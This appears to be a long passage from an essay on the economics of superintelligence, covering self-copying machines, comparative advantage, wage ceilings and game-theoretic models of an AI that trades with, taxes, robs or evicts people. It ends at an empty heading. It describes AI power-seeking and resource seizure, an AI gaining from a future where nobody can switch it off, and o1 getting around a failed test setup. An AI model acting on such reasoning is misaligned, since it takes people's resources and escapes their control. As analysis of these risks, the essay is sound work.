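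The argument is right as long as the chain of ownership leads back to humans. A foundation with no human beneficiaries would break that chain, and so would a company that bought back all its own shares, if the law allowed it. Alexander himself considers a philanthropist who endows an automated charity for mathematical research. He expects such bodies to have influence only in proportion to their share of the money, which might be 0.1%. That seems reasonable initially, but the share could grow if the charity reinvested everything while human investors spent most of their income.

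His other worry is that each layer of companies might serve the layer beneath it slightly badly. If each of a hundred layers preserved 99% of the purpose passed up from the layer below, about 37% of the original human purpose would remain. Real companies don't lose human purposes at a fixed rate, though, and their owners can step in when profits disappear.

### Machines that make too many copies

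*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people could also lose out while still owning everything. Human consumers own the firms and the electricity supply, and firms decide how much electricity to give each machine. Each machine's software sets a number, *h*. The machine first makes *h* copies of itself and then uses its remaining capacity to make goods for people.

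Every machine wears out after one round, so the best setting for people is 1. The machines then replace themselves exactly, and all the remaining output goes to consumers. But a copying error might create a machine with a setting of 1.005, which makes half a percent too many copies, all with the same error.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop the error from spreading. Machines with settings above 1 become worthless, so firms give them less electricity and they do not multiply faster than the others. If buyers can't distinguish the machines at all, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the rest and gradually take over.

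Ely and Szentes are most interested in the case between these two, where buyers see a slightly inaccurate measurement of how many copies a machine has made. Suppose the measurement is never wrong by more than 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. A correct machine can produce any reading from 0.9 to 1.1, so only readings above 1.1 expose a faulty one. The machine with a setting of 1.005 produces such a reading about once in 800 measurements. Even if people destroyed every copy it made on those occasions, the number of its descendants would grow by about 0.37% per generation. After 1,000 generations, there would be about 42 times as many.

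Versions that devote even more of their output to making machines can then invade in the same way. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and humans consume nothing. The prices of machines and electricity also fall to zero, so people receive no income from the economy even though they own all of it.

The proof holds for any measurement accuracy short of perfect, but it assumes that errors become gradually rarer as they get larger. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same faulty machine would give an abnormal reading 2.5% of the time. Destroying its copies on those occasions would reduce the number of its descendants by about 2% per generation, and the proof would fail.

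The model also assumes that people cannot change the software and that machines always copy themselves. A firm that could reinstall a checked version on every new machine would remove errors before they built up. In the model, consumers have no use for electricity at home and no government to act for them, and each firm is too small to affect prices. In reality, people who were running out of food and owned every power station would presumably cut off the machines' power long before consumption reached zero, if they still could. The result is best read as a warning that legal ownership brings people nothing if they can't tell what their machines are doing.

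### What a one-way flow would require

Value flows one way only if the machines receive something from people, such as land or the savings that paid for the first data centres, and give nothing comparable back. A machine-only economy does not meet this condition by itself because, as osmarks objected to mkualquiera, isolation differs from loss.

For that to happen, every route by which value could return has to be closed. This gives five conditions:

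1. The AI systems act on their own account, so no owner receives their income.
2. Their wants are unlimited and do not include human goods or services.
3. They can make or seize every input they need, and so never have to buy one from people.
4. Human claims on them, such as loans and leases, lapse or go unpaid.
5. Governments cannot tax them, or do not pass the revenue on to people.

If AI systems have owners, the systems' income returns to those owners as dividends or higher share prices. Korinek regards large technology companies as early examples of artificially intelligent agents, partly because their shareholders have very limited control. But shareholders with no say in how a company is run can still receive dividends or sell their shares. The exceptions are owners like those in Ely and Szentes's model, who hold title to machines that earn them nothing.

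If the systems want human goods, value returns as purchases and wages. This could happen even if they wanted only novels written by people, though the novelists would receive most of the money. If their wants are limited, they leave the remaining land and energy to people once they have enough. They might also hand over a cure for a disease, as mkualquiera suggested. A system with unlimited wants would give something away only if it expected to gain by it.

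If the systems need even one input that only people can provide, they have to pay for it. The payment might be rent for a site, or wages if some essential step needs human labour. How much money flows back to people depends on how badly the systems need the input and how many people compete to supply it. A lease safeguards this flow better than a one-time sale of land.

Purchases by machines also explain why people would keep getting cheap goods. A system that needs human inputs has to earn money or offer something in exchange, so people who buy its services benefit. Once it can take or make everything it uses, and its goals don't otherwise involve people, it has no use for their money and no reason to serve them.

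If human claims hold, value returns to people as interest, repayments and rent, as in Hanson's model. A loan brings in money only until it is repaid, whereas a lease on land can last as long as the machines need the site. If a government can collect taxes, it can support people who own nothing. In the example with 600 machines, if a government took 36% of the rent on land and gave it to people, the same land could support 100 humans and 400 machines, just as if people had owned 36% of it.

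The flow of value is completely one-way only if all five conditions hold at once, because if any one fails, some value returns to humans. The flow can be nearly one-way with fewer. If AI systems met every condition except that they paid a 0.1% tax, some value would return, but not enough to help most people.

The five conditions are not independent, because a system strong enough to seize a power station could probably also ignore its lenders and the tax office. Suppose each condition had a 50% chance of holding. All five would hold about 3% of the time if they were independent, but 12.5% of the time if a single loss of control brought about the last three together. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real chances.

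Korinek shows that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible", but does not estimate how likely it is. No AI system today can mine ore, make chips and build power stations without human workers, and people or their companies own the existing systems. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect that agents able to carry out long, complex tasks with little direct oversight may be at work across the economy within a decade. Owners would then find it harder to see what their systems were doing, which is the problem in Ely and Szentes's model, but this would not by itself give the systems property or free them from their debts.

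## Trade theory and the value of human work

An AI system that could make everything it needs might still buy some things from people, because time spent making one thing is time not spent on another. The economist David Ricardo formalised this point in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything faster, as long as each has a comparative advantage in something. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it would give up less of other goods to make it than its partner would.

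Suppose that in an hour a robot can produce 60 designs or carry out 12 repairs, while a person can produce one design or carry out two repairs. The robot is faster at both, but it gives up five designs for every repair it carries out, while the person gives up only half a design. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in repairs.

Without trade, a person who splits ten hours evenly between designing and repairing ends up with 5 designs and 10 repairs. If the robot trades two designs per repair, the person can spend all ten hours on repairs, keep 10 of them and sell the other 10 for 20 designs, ending up with 15 more designs than without trade. The robot also gains, because it pays 20 designs for repairs that would have taken it 50 minutes, long enough to make 50 designs. Any price between half a design and five designs per repair makes both better off.

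The robot's gain from trade also has to exceed the time it spends dealing with a person. It could do a repair itself in five minutes, and the two designs it gives in exchange take two minutes to make, so the trade saves it three minutes. If explaining the job and checking the result takes longer than that, the robot will do the repair itself or offer less. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves a related result for jobs made up of several steps. Because of the steps before and after it, a step at which people hold the comparative advantage can go to AI in the cheapest arrangement, however wide that advantage is.

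### Better uses for computing power

The blogger Noah Smith applied Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). He argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at every task, provided that something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. The limit he has in mind is computing power, or compute.

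*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives an example in which a certain amount of compute can provide either a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the compute for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor keeps the job. Smith argues that this remains true however much compute there is, because a richer society wants more from AI and the value of its best uses keeps rising.

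That last step is doubtful, because the most valuable uses of compute may already have all they need. Suppose compute becomes plentiful enough to rent for $900 instead of $2,000. A patient who wants one appointment gains $100 by choosing the AI, and would see the human doctor only for a fee below $100. If the rent fell below $800, the patient would choose the AI even if the doctor worked for free. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in some other work, but the principle doesn't determine how much that work would pay.

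### The ceiling on wages

In the robot example, nobody will pay a person more than five designs for a repair, because a robot can do the repair in the time it takes to make five designs. A person does two repairs an hour, so the hourly wage cannot exceed ten designs, which a robot makes in ten minutes.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives the same ceiling for a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it gets enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. In the long run, a worker then earns at most

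*wage = value of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker*

People would not escape this ceiling by specialising in work that machines leave to them. If robots multiplied and made only designs, they would have more and more designs but the same number of repairs. Eventually some robots would start doing repairs, and from then on a repair would trade for five designs whoever did it. People would get the best price that trade can offer them, but that price would stop rising. As Restrepo points out, Ricardo's theory never required both countries to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

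Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives food and energy production as likely examples. He calls all other work supplementary, a group that might include crafts, hospitality and much academic economics. Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Pay for that human work would still be limited by the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker, because a machine would take over any craft that paid more.

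Labour's share of income falls towards zero in this model because compute grows and the human workforce does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. That is still far fewer than the brains of the world's eight billion people. But if compute reached 10³⁰ operations per second, labour's share could be at most 0.8%, even on the higher estimate for the brain. Brain operations are only a rough guide to the compute needed to replace a worker.

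Workers can earn good wages even if their share of total income is tiny. In the basic model, the value of compute settles at a constant level, and so do wages. But Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research that keeps raising what a unit of compute can produce. His formulas imply that wages then rise too. If compute grew by 20% a year and research added 10% a year to productivity, output would grow by 32% a year and wages by 10%. After twenty years, wages would be nearly seven times as high and output about 258 times as high. Smith's hope of rising pay is therefore compatible with the ceiling on wages, as long as research keeps raising that ceiling.

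Better software has the opposite effect, because it reduces the compute needed to replace a worker. A 2026 article on Econlib acknowledges that sufficiently cheap compute would lower wages, and reports that the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. It offers physical limits as reassurance, calculating that chips can become only about 140 times denser before their parts are one atom wide. But the 140 is a ratio of widths. On a flat chip, parts 140 times narrower in both directions would fit nearly 20,000 times as densely. Software can also improve even when chips do not.

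Workers may get little warning before their wages fall. If compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, people who do the last task that AI has not mastered can earn very high wages because nobody else can do it. Restrepo shows that their pay drops suddenly to the ceiling when the software arrives. Employment figures might not reveal the drop, since *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that AI can lower wages without reducing employment. In that model, people stay employed if they accept pay that reflects the cost of compute and their productivity relative to AI, as long as they couldn't get more elsewhere.

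### A zone without AI

Instead of trading with machines, people could make things for one another. Before superintelligence, humans traded only with other humans, a state economists call autarky. If trade with machines stopped, or its terms were terrible, people could presumably return to autarky and be no worse off than before.

Restrepo uses this to prove that total wages cannot fall. Suppose 1,000 workers with a typical mix of skills produced $50 million a year before AI, or $50,000 each, and the new economy pays them only $40,000 on average. An employer could hire them all for $40 million and have them work in a zone without AI, where they would again produce $50 million. Employers would compete for these workers until average pay returned to $50,000. The proof covers only total wages, so some individuals can still lose heavily.

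The workers in the zone also need tools. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that people may be unable to afford them if capital produces more when AI uses it. A farmer who borrows $10,000 at 5% interest to buy a tractor pays $500 a year in interest, which is worthwhile if the tractor adds $1,000 a year to the harvest. If investors can earn 30% from AI, the same loan costs $3,000 a year, and the farmer is better off with a spade. Restrepo's proof avoids this problem by assuming that only compute and human skill are scarce.

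Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, include capital and prove a more general theorem under these assumptions:

- doubling all inputs doubles output;
- the interest rate stays constant;
- all markets are perfectly competitive;
- consumers at every income level divide their spending in the same way.

Any improvement in technology then raises the real wage of at least one type of worker. The average wage rises too if investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. If workers can move freely between occupations, all of them gain. In the journal version, Caselli and Manning (2019) state the main result more cautiously, writing that new technology is "unlikely" to lower everyone's wages.

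The reasoning is easier to follow in a simple version from a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, which *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) rediscovered. In a competitive market, the costs of making a good worth 1 must add up to 1:

*wage × labour used + (1 + interest rate) × capital used = 1*

Suppose a good sells for 1 and takes half a day of labour and 0.5 units of capital. At an interest rate of 10%, capital costs 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for half a day's work, or 0.90 a day. A new machine then cuts the labour to a tenth of a day but needs 0.75 units of capital. Capital now costs 0.825, which leaves 0.175 for a tenth of a day's work, or 1.75 a day. The machine replaces four fifths of the labour in each good, and wages nearly double. This happens because firms can build as many machines as they like at the same interest rate but can't build workers, so they expand and bid up wages.

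If the rush to buy machines pushed the interest rate up to 22%, the wage would be 0.85, lower than at the start. In a comment on the rediscovery, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo had a project in which the result similarly fails because the supply of capital is less than perfectly elastic.

The theorem also depends on machines not being workers. Caselli and Manning note that if robots could do everything people do, labour would no longer be scarce. Wages and all prices would fall to zero in their model, giving "total abundance", but the model doesn't describe how an economy would get there. They also warn that if robots needed a scarce material such as a rare earth, its owners might receive the gains instead of workers. The theorem is therefore little reassurance about a superintelligence that needs land or energy.

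### When machines want the same land

Ricardo's countries each kept their own land and workers, so trade could not leave either with fewer resources than it had alone. An AI economy on Earth would use the same land and energy as people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when conditions differ too much from those it was made for. The most important of these assumptions is probably that each side has its own resources.

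Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for output in which labour *L* includes AI workers, *K* is capital, *T* is land and *A* is the level of technology:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^a × *K*^b × *T*^c

The exponents add up to 1. If they are 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and AI multiplies the workforce by ten while capital stays the same, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, because only land has become scarcer relative to labor. If both grow a thousandfold, wages halve, and doubling *A* returns them to their original level.

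In this formula, the scarcity of land alone lowers wages slowly. Labour and capital would both have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut wages to a tenth of their starting level. But the formula has only one good, so it doesn't show how higher rents would affect the price of food, which requires more land than most goods do. Rents rise about 500-fold when labour and capital grow a thousandfold.

Barnett expects new technology to outweigh these effects for many years but not forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages fall. In an economy of humans alone, they would stop falling at subsistence, because starvation would reduce the number of workers. With AI, they could fall to the cost of powering a machine that does the same work.

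Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses, and the atom argument does little to support them, since it shows only that growth must slow sometime in the next 30,000 years. The 20-year figure seems to rest more on the worry that AI workers will multiply faster than factories and railways. Barnett also says that low wages need not mean starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

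The autarky argument can fail if AI makes land too expensive. Suppose a tenant farmer harvests 3 tonnes of grain a year from a rented hectare. At $1,000 a tonne and a rent of $1,000, he has $2,000 left. Then an AI company finds that it could earn $6,000 a year by putting solar panels on the hectare, and the landlord raises the rent to $6,000. Even if the farmer sells his whole harvest, he can't pay unless grain rises to at least $2,000 a tonne. If he needs to keep a tonne to live on, grain has to reach $3,000. At that price, a baker who earns $2,000 a year goes hungry unless her pay rises. The farmer and the baker can't form a separate economy without AI because they can't afford the land.

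A farmer who owns the hectare is safe, because he can either keep growing 3 tonnes and ignore the company or take the $6,000. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof breaks down when other resources are scarce, but he argues that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That total could rise even while people without land lost everything.

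Markets have diverted necessities from people before. Smith's essay mentions agribusinesses that use most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households sometimes run short, and crop exports that may have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s. In his 2026 introduction, he says the real danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and he calls for laws to limit how much of each data centres can use. He also thinks compute may run into other limits first, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. This is a fair description of chipmaking today, but a superintelligence might find a cheaper way to make chips.

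The peaceful separation that mkualquiera described is therefore safe for people only if they keep the resources they need to live. If the machines left for the asteroids, people would have the whole Earth to themselves. They would lose cheap machine-made goods and might have to relearn some skills, but they could eventually live about as well as before. Machines that stayed could obey the law and pay every landlord the market rent, yet still leave tenants without food. Separation on a shared planet would require people to keep enough land and energy outside the market, as in the reservation that Korinek and Stiglitz proposed.

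### Horses and people

Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something when motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers collapsed anyway. According to Smith, this was because horses took up city land and human care that had become more valuable elsewhere, not because of food, since calories were getting cheaper. Simon thought horses differed from people because the number of horses depended on the market. It fell when demand for their work fell, whereas people do not disappear when employers stop needing them.

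In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) replies to Barnett with three reasons why people would do better than horses did. The first is that people and AI are not perfect substitutes. An engine was about equally superior to a horse at every task, but AI might replace 1,000 programmers and only two economists. The robot that is 60 times as fast at designs and six times as fast at repairs also has an uneven advantage. Even workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes, so Tabarrok thinks AI and people probably would not be either. If they are not, more AI raises how much people can produce, though he admits that the price of what they make may fall by more than their output rises.

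This argument answers Barnett's simplest formula but not Restrepo's model, in which wages still have a ceiling even though the compute needed to replace a person varies by task. Unequal abilities determine which jobs people keep longest and how high the ceiling is.

Tabarrok's second reason is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. Farmers still make a living although food is far cheaper, because a tractor lets each of them grow much more. He expects people to keep moving up this way, until everyone runs a research laboratory or a company staffed by AI. But a superintelligence would also be better than people at running the laboratory. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes people's advantage in steering AI as "strictly provisional", because a task that once needed human intuition becomes routine when machines learn to measure it.

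One reader of *What about the horses?* objected that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and hundreds of thousands of dollars, while starting up another AI worker takes about 20 minutes. The cost of raising a child is the less serious problem, since parents rarely have children to make a profit, and a worker, once grown, needs to earn only enough to live on. The speed of copying is more serious, because competition between the copies would hold the price of their work close to what it costs to run them, as in Korinek's model.

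Tabarrok's third reason is that people own AI and will spend the proceeds on things people make. He accepts that wages could still fall if robots became good at physical work while AI added little to technology or incomes, or if people spent most of their lives in virtual worlds and wanted mainly status goods made by AI.

### The "economic black hole"

*Economic Black Holes and Labor Singularities* (Yano and Furukawa, 2020) also uses a black hole as a metaphor, but its black hole pulls in workers and is unrelated to mkualquiera's, which swallows value.

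The model economy has a continuous range of sectors, ranked by how well people perform in them relative to AI. AI copies itself and grows faster than the human population. It takes over the sectors where it has the greatest advantage, and workers crowd into the others. When AI has taken over 90% of the sectors, all workers are in the remaining 10%, at an average of ten times the density they would have if spread evenly across the economy. As time goes to infinity, all workers end up in the single most "labor friendly" sector, the economic black hole.

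Everybody has a job throughout this process, and wages even rise relative to the price of AI. They stop rising when a wage can buy the amount of AI needed to replace a worker in the last sector, which is the same ceiling Restrepo describes.

Yano and Furukawa then assume that each sector can use only a limited number of workers and that extra workers produce nothing. Unemployment begins when the remaining sectors are full, and after a finite time AI does all the work. The assumption is strong, since an extra worker usually produces something even in a crowded workshop. But a similar limit might apply to performers competing for an audience, because listeners have limited time.

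### Work that buyers want from humans

The last human sector might be one where buyers specifically want a person. If no amount of compute could replace that person, the ceiling on wages would disappear. Restrepo assumes that no such work exists. He argues that a therapist's human touch may be valuable, but that an AI could make up for lacking it by knowing the patient perfectly and always being available. He also argues that few parents would deny a sick child better treatment because a machine provided it.

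His argument is persuasive for services that people buy for their results, but weaker where the human is part of what they are buying. Chess programs have been stronger than the best players for decades, but people still watch humans play each other. A portrait by a particular painter can also confer status because her working hours are limited, and it would still do so if machines made a million better pictures.

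Physical work might also last for some time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that moving and handling objects, which come easily to people, require enormous amounts of computation. If essential physical tasks take enough compute to automate, people can keep doing them and earn a positive share of income for a long time. They keep that share forever only if no amount of compute can automate the tasks, or if the supply of compute stops growing.

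Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that human work probably won't remain a luxury that rich people keep wanting more of. Enjoying it takes time, and someone who spends an evening listening to a human pianist gives up machine-made entertainment that may be far better in other ways. The essay suggests that wages might still rise, because people could gain from trade with machines even as their share of income shrank.

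The value returned this way would depend on how much AI income reaches human buyers and what share of it they spend on human work. If they received $10 trillion a year from AI and spent 5% of it on carers, performers and craftspeople, those workers would receive $500 billion a year. Split evenly, that is $5,000 each for 100 million workers, or $500 each for a billion. If the buyers' AI income grew tenfold, these payments would also grow tenfold if the share stayed at 5%, but would not grow at all if it fell to 0.5%.

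An AI acting on its own account would spend nothing on concerts unless it wanted the music itself.

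## Whether a superintelligence would pay for what it wants

Ricardo's principle compares trading with producing everything alone, so it does not cover a party that can take what the other has. In an example from the essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both gain, since the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

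The essay estimates that if the person makes a hundred videos a day, the AI would try to seize his energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. This seems to ignore what the AI would lose by failing. A day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules, and stealing a day's energy would gain it a million, so if a failed attempt ended the trade, the AI would need a better than one in a thousand chance of success. The gains from trade therefore protect the person only a little. The essay concludes that people who can already protect their resources can expect an AI to trade with them, and that trade gives no extra security to people who can't.

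### A gap for sunlight

Mkualquiera hoped that superintelligent machines would leave people alone because the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, responds to the same hope among people who want to speed up AI development. He imagines a superintelligence that encloses the Sun in a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the energy it could collect. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that being able to spare the sunlight would not give the superintelligence a reason to do so, just as being able to afford $77 does not give Arnault a reason to hand it to a stranger.

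People might offer to buy the sunlight instead. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere, even if he values the biscuit at more than $77. Likewise, people would have to use the sunlight to make something worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with the same sunlight, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

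Yudkowsky intends the argument to refute only the claim that the size of the solar system makes people safe, and it does. But if a superintelligence has even a slight reason to keep people alive, it still matters how little it would have to give up to do so. An AI that cared very little about humanity might give up one part in 2.2 billion of its resources, but not a tenth. Yudkowsky replies that an AI that cared would not need a large solar system to keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

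The argument also requires at least one superintelligence that wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because companies would replace an AI content with one solar panel in the woods. He cites a security test in which the target software failed to start, and OpenAI's model o1 found a way to start it and make it print the answer. The test is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but little evidence of unlimited wants, since the model was trying to get only one answer.

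### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues that people would gain a great deal from trading with ants if the two could communicate. She is responding to people who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans, who often point out that humans don't trade with ants. She estimates that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 worth of sugar a day. Meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass, so such a colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, where human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear pipes or look for leaks inside walls. Even a simple deal, in which people put honey in the garden and ants stay out of the house, would benefit both sides.

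Nobody can get ants' services by force, because killing ants yields only dirt and a few crumbs. Grace therefore thinks that great power does not by itself make theft better than trade, and that people fail to trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want. A superintelligence would be able to tell humans what it wants.

Grace's reply works best for skills that the stronger party lacks. Ants can walk through a pipe and people can't, but people would have few such skills to offer a superintelligence. She concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people, though she expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while. She also suggests that AI might keep trading with ants for longer than with humans.

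Useful skills would not be enough to save ants whose nest lies on a building site, because the ants would have to be worth more to the builder than the site. Yudkowsky mentions the European settlement of the Americas, where the colonists did not necessarily value the inhabitants' labour more than their land. The colonists bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for generations and also took most of their land, which shows that one group can trade with another and still steal its land.

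### Theft that people can punish

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models the choice between trade and theft as a series of games. The superintelligence in these games gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc.

In the first game, people can punish theft. The AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and people then decide whether to respond. They can recover stolen zinc and impose a fine or limit the AI's electricity or computing power, but this costs them something too. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs. As an invented example, suppose that a shipment is worth 10 to the AI and 5 to its owners, that the market price is 6, and that punishing a theft costs people 2:

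| What happens | The AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | 4 | 1 |
| The AI steals it and people punish the theft | −8 | −2 |
| The AI steals it and people do nothing | 10 | −5 |

Thompson solves the game by working backward from the end. If the AI has stolen the zinc, people will punish it, because losing 2 is better than losing 5. The AI expects this, so it buys the zinc for a payoff of 4 rather than stealing it for a payoff of −8. People keep their property and receive the full market price.

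If punishment cost 6, people would put up with the theft, and the AI would steal the zinc because it preferred 10 to 4. The result therefore depends on punishment costing people less than the theft does. Stealing a tenth of the shipment costs its owners only 0.5, so they would not spend 2 to punish it, and ten such thefts would empty the warehouse. People could deter small thefts by punishing them at a loss to build a reputation, but the game has only one round. The game also assumes that people notice every theft, which may not hold if a superintelligence keeps the accounts.

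### Rivals to flee to

Thompson next assumes the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it steals everything, people can move part of their zinc production into a rival's territory. The AI can also "skim", taking little enough that people would rather stay. The game repeats forever, and a single full theft makes people leave for good.

Let *S* be the AI's payoff in the year it steals everything, *s* its payoff in each later year from what remains, and *T* its yearly payoff from skimming. The AI multiplies next year's payoffs by a discount factor, δ, which is close to 1 if it is patient. It skims if

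*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

If stealing brings 10 in the first year and 5 a year afterwards, while skimming brings 7 every year, the threshold discount factor is 3/5. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values skimming at 70 and stealing at 55, so it skims. With a factor of 0.5, it values skimming at 14 and stealing at 15, so it steals everything.

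People keep as much as it takes to stop them from leaving for a rival AI, which may be quite a lot if moving is easy and the rivals take little. Thompson assumes that a rival would take less, for instance because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If all the rivals agreed to take everything, people would gain nothing by leaving. The threat to leave also works only if people can take what the AI wants with them. A smelting company can rebuild its furnaces elsewhere, but a farmer who flees has to leave his field behind, so an AI that wants the field loses nothing when he goes.

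### A ruler with no rival

If people cannot leave, a single dominant AI has what the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest" in their output. If it takes everything this year, people have little reason to make zinc next year. Thompson replaces skimming with a tax that leaves them enough to keep producing. The condition for taxing instead of stealing is the same as for skimming, except that *s* is now lower than *S* because people have given up rather than left.

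Thompson expects the AI to pass this test. It can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He concludes it would behave like a "rational autocrat". He thinks it might limit its own powers with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, since people who trusted the limit would produce more.

The model doesn't determine how high the tax would be, which depends on how much people cut their output as the tax rises. If they would keep making zinc as long as they had enough food, the AI could take everything except the food.

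Thompson presents both outcomes as catastrophes avoided, but in both, value flows almost entirely from people to the AI. The AI never buys anything in either game, because skimming or taxing always gets it more, and Thompson writes that people get nothing in return for the tax. Some value might come back as upkeep. He argues that a patient AI that enslaved people would provide healthcare, food and education if this increased what it could extract. By the same reasoning, it would stop adding to that upkeep once the extra spending exceeded the extra value it could extract.

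### Payment in advance

The fourth game is based on Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI now has only one chance to rob people, so it has no interest in their future. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has made, and people move first by choosing whether to produce a large surplus for sale or only enough for themselves.

If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only for themselves, the AI has three options. Suppose that stealing what little there is would bring it 1, ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere would bring 3, and buying a full shipment would bring 4. Since the shipment doesn't exist yet, the AI has to pay now and wait. It does so if

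β ≥ 3/4

where β is its discount factor for the wait. In Thompson's notation, the threshold is the payoff from ignoring people divided by the payoff from trade.

A patient AI therefore pays in advance, and people receive the full value of the trade. By Thompson's own ranking of people's payoffs, trade is their best outcome and taxation leaves them with a loss, although he describes them as worse off under trade than under the taxing ruler. An impatient AI ignores people, and they live at subsistence. They don't need to organise a strike, because anyone who builds up a surplus loses it.

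The payment is less secure than it looks. The model assumes that the AI can't take back what it paid, but an AI strong enough to steal zinc could presumably also take back gold or machinery. It couldn't take back food that people had eaten or a vaccine they had received, so these payments would be much safer. The model also assumes that the AI can't force people to work. If it could, people couldn't withhold their output. Finally, people who have already been paid can save themselves effort by making nothing. In the model, they keep their promise only if the threat of the AI seizing what they have outweighs the effort saved.

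### When the land is worth more than the work

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted. But his last three games also depend on human output being worth something to the AI. He bases this on comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence could use its processing power for interstellar engineering and leave zinc mining to people. However, if it could build a simple robot to mine zinc, it would hardly need its best processors for that.

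If human output were worth nothing to a superintelligence, taxing people would bring it nothing, and it would not mind if they fled or stopped working. It would have no reason to pay in advance, however patient it was. Only punishing the AI would still protect people, and without that they would keep only what it did not want.

Thompson suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI to reduce the harm it causes, such as pollution, and that they would be willing to pay more as the harm grew. But they may have nothing to pay with, and an AI that needs nothing from people may not accept any bribe. If it did, value would again flow from people to the AI, though people would get cleaner air in return.

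Land makes matters worse, because an AI that wants it gains by removing the people on it. The farmer's hectare that yields $3,000 of grain a year could earn $6,000 under solar panels. Suppose a ruling AI can tax away $2,000 of the grain and leave the farmer the rest to live on. It would earn $4,000 a year more if it removed him and installed the panels. If clearing the land and overcoming resistance cost $100,000, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would value the extra income at $80,000 and leave the farmer alone. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would value it at $400,000 and remove him.

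In Thompson's games, the AI can rob people or tax them but can't replace them, which is why patience always helps people in his results. A patient AI favours whatever yields the most in the long run. If its only alternative to taxing people is a single raid, it taxes them, but if it can permanently replace them with machines on the land, patience makes eviction more attractive. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, likewise finds that a more patient AI gains more from seizing control, because it values a future in which nobody can switch it off.

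Some safety researchers suggest building AIs that care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI with short-term goals would rob people instead of taxing them. His warning applies if the AI values human work above human land, but a short-sighted AI might be safer if it values the land more.

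### Striking first

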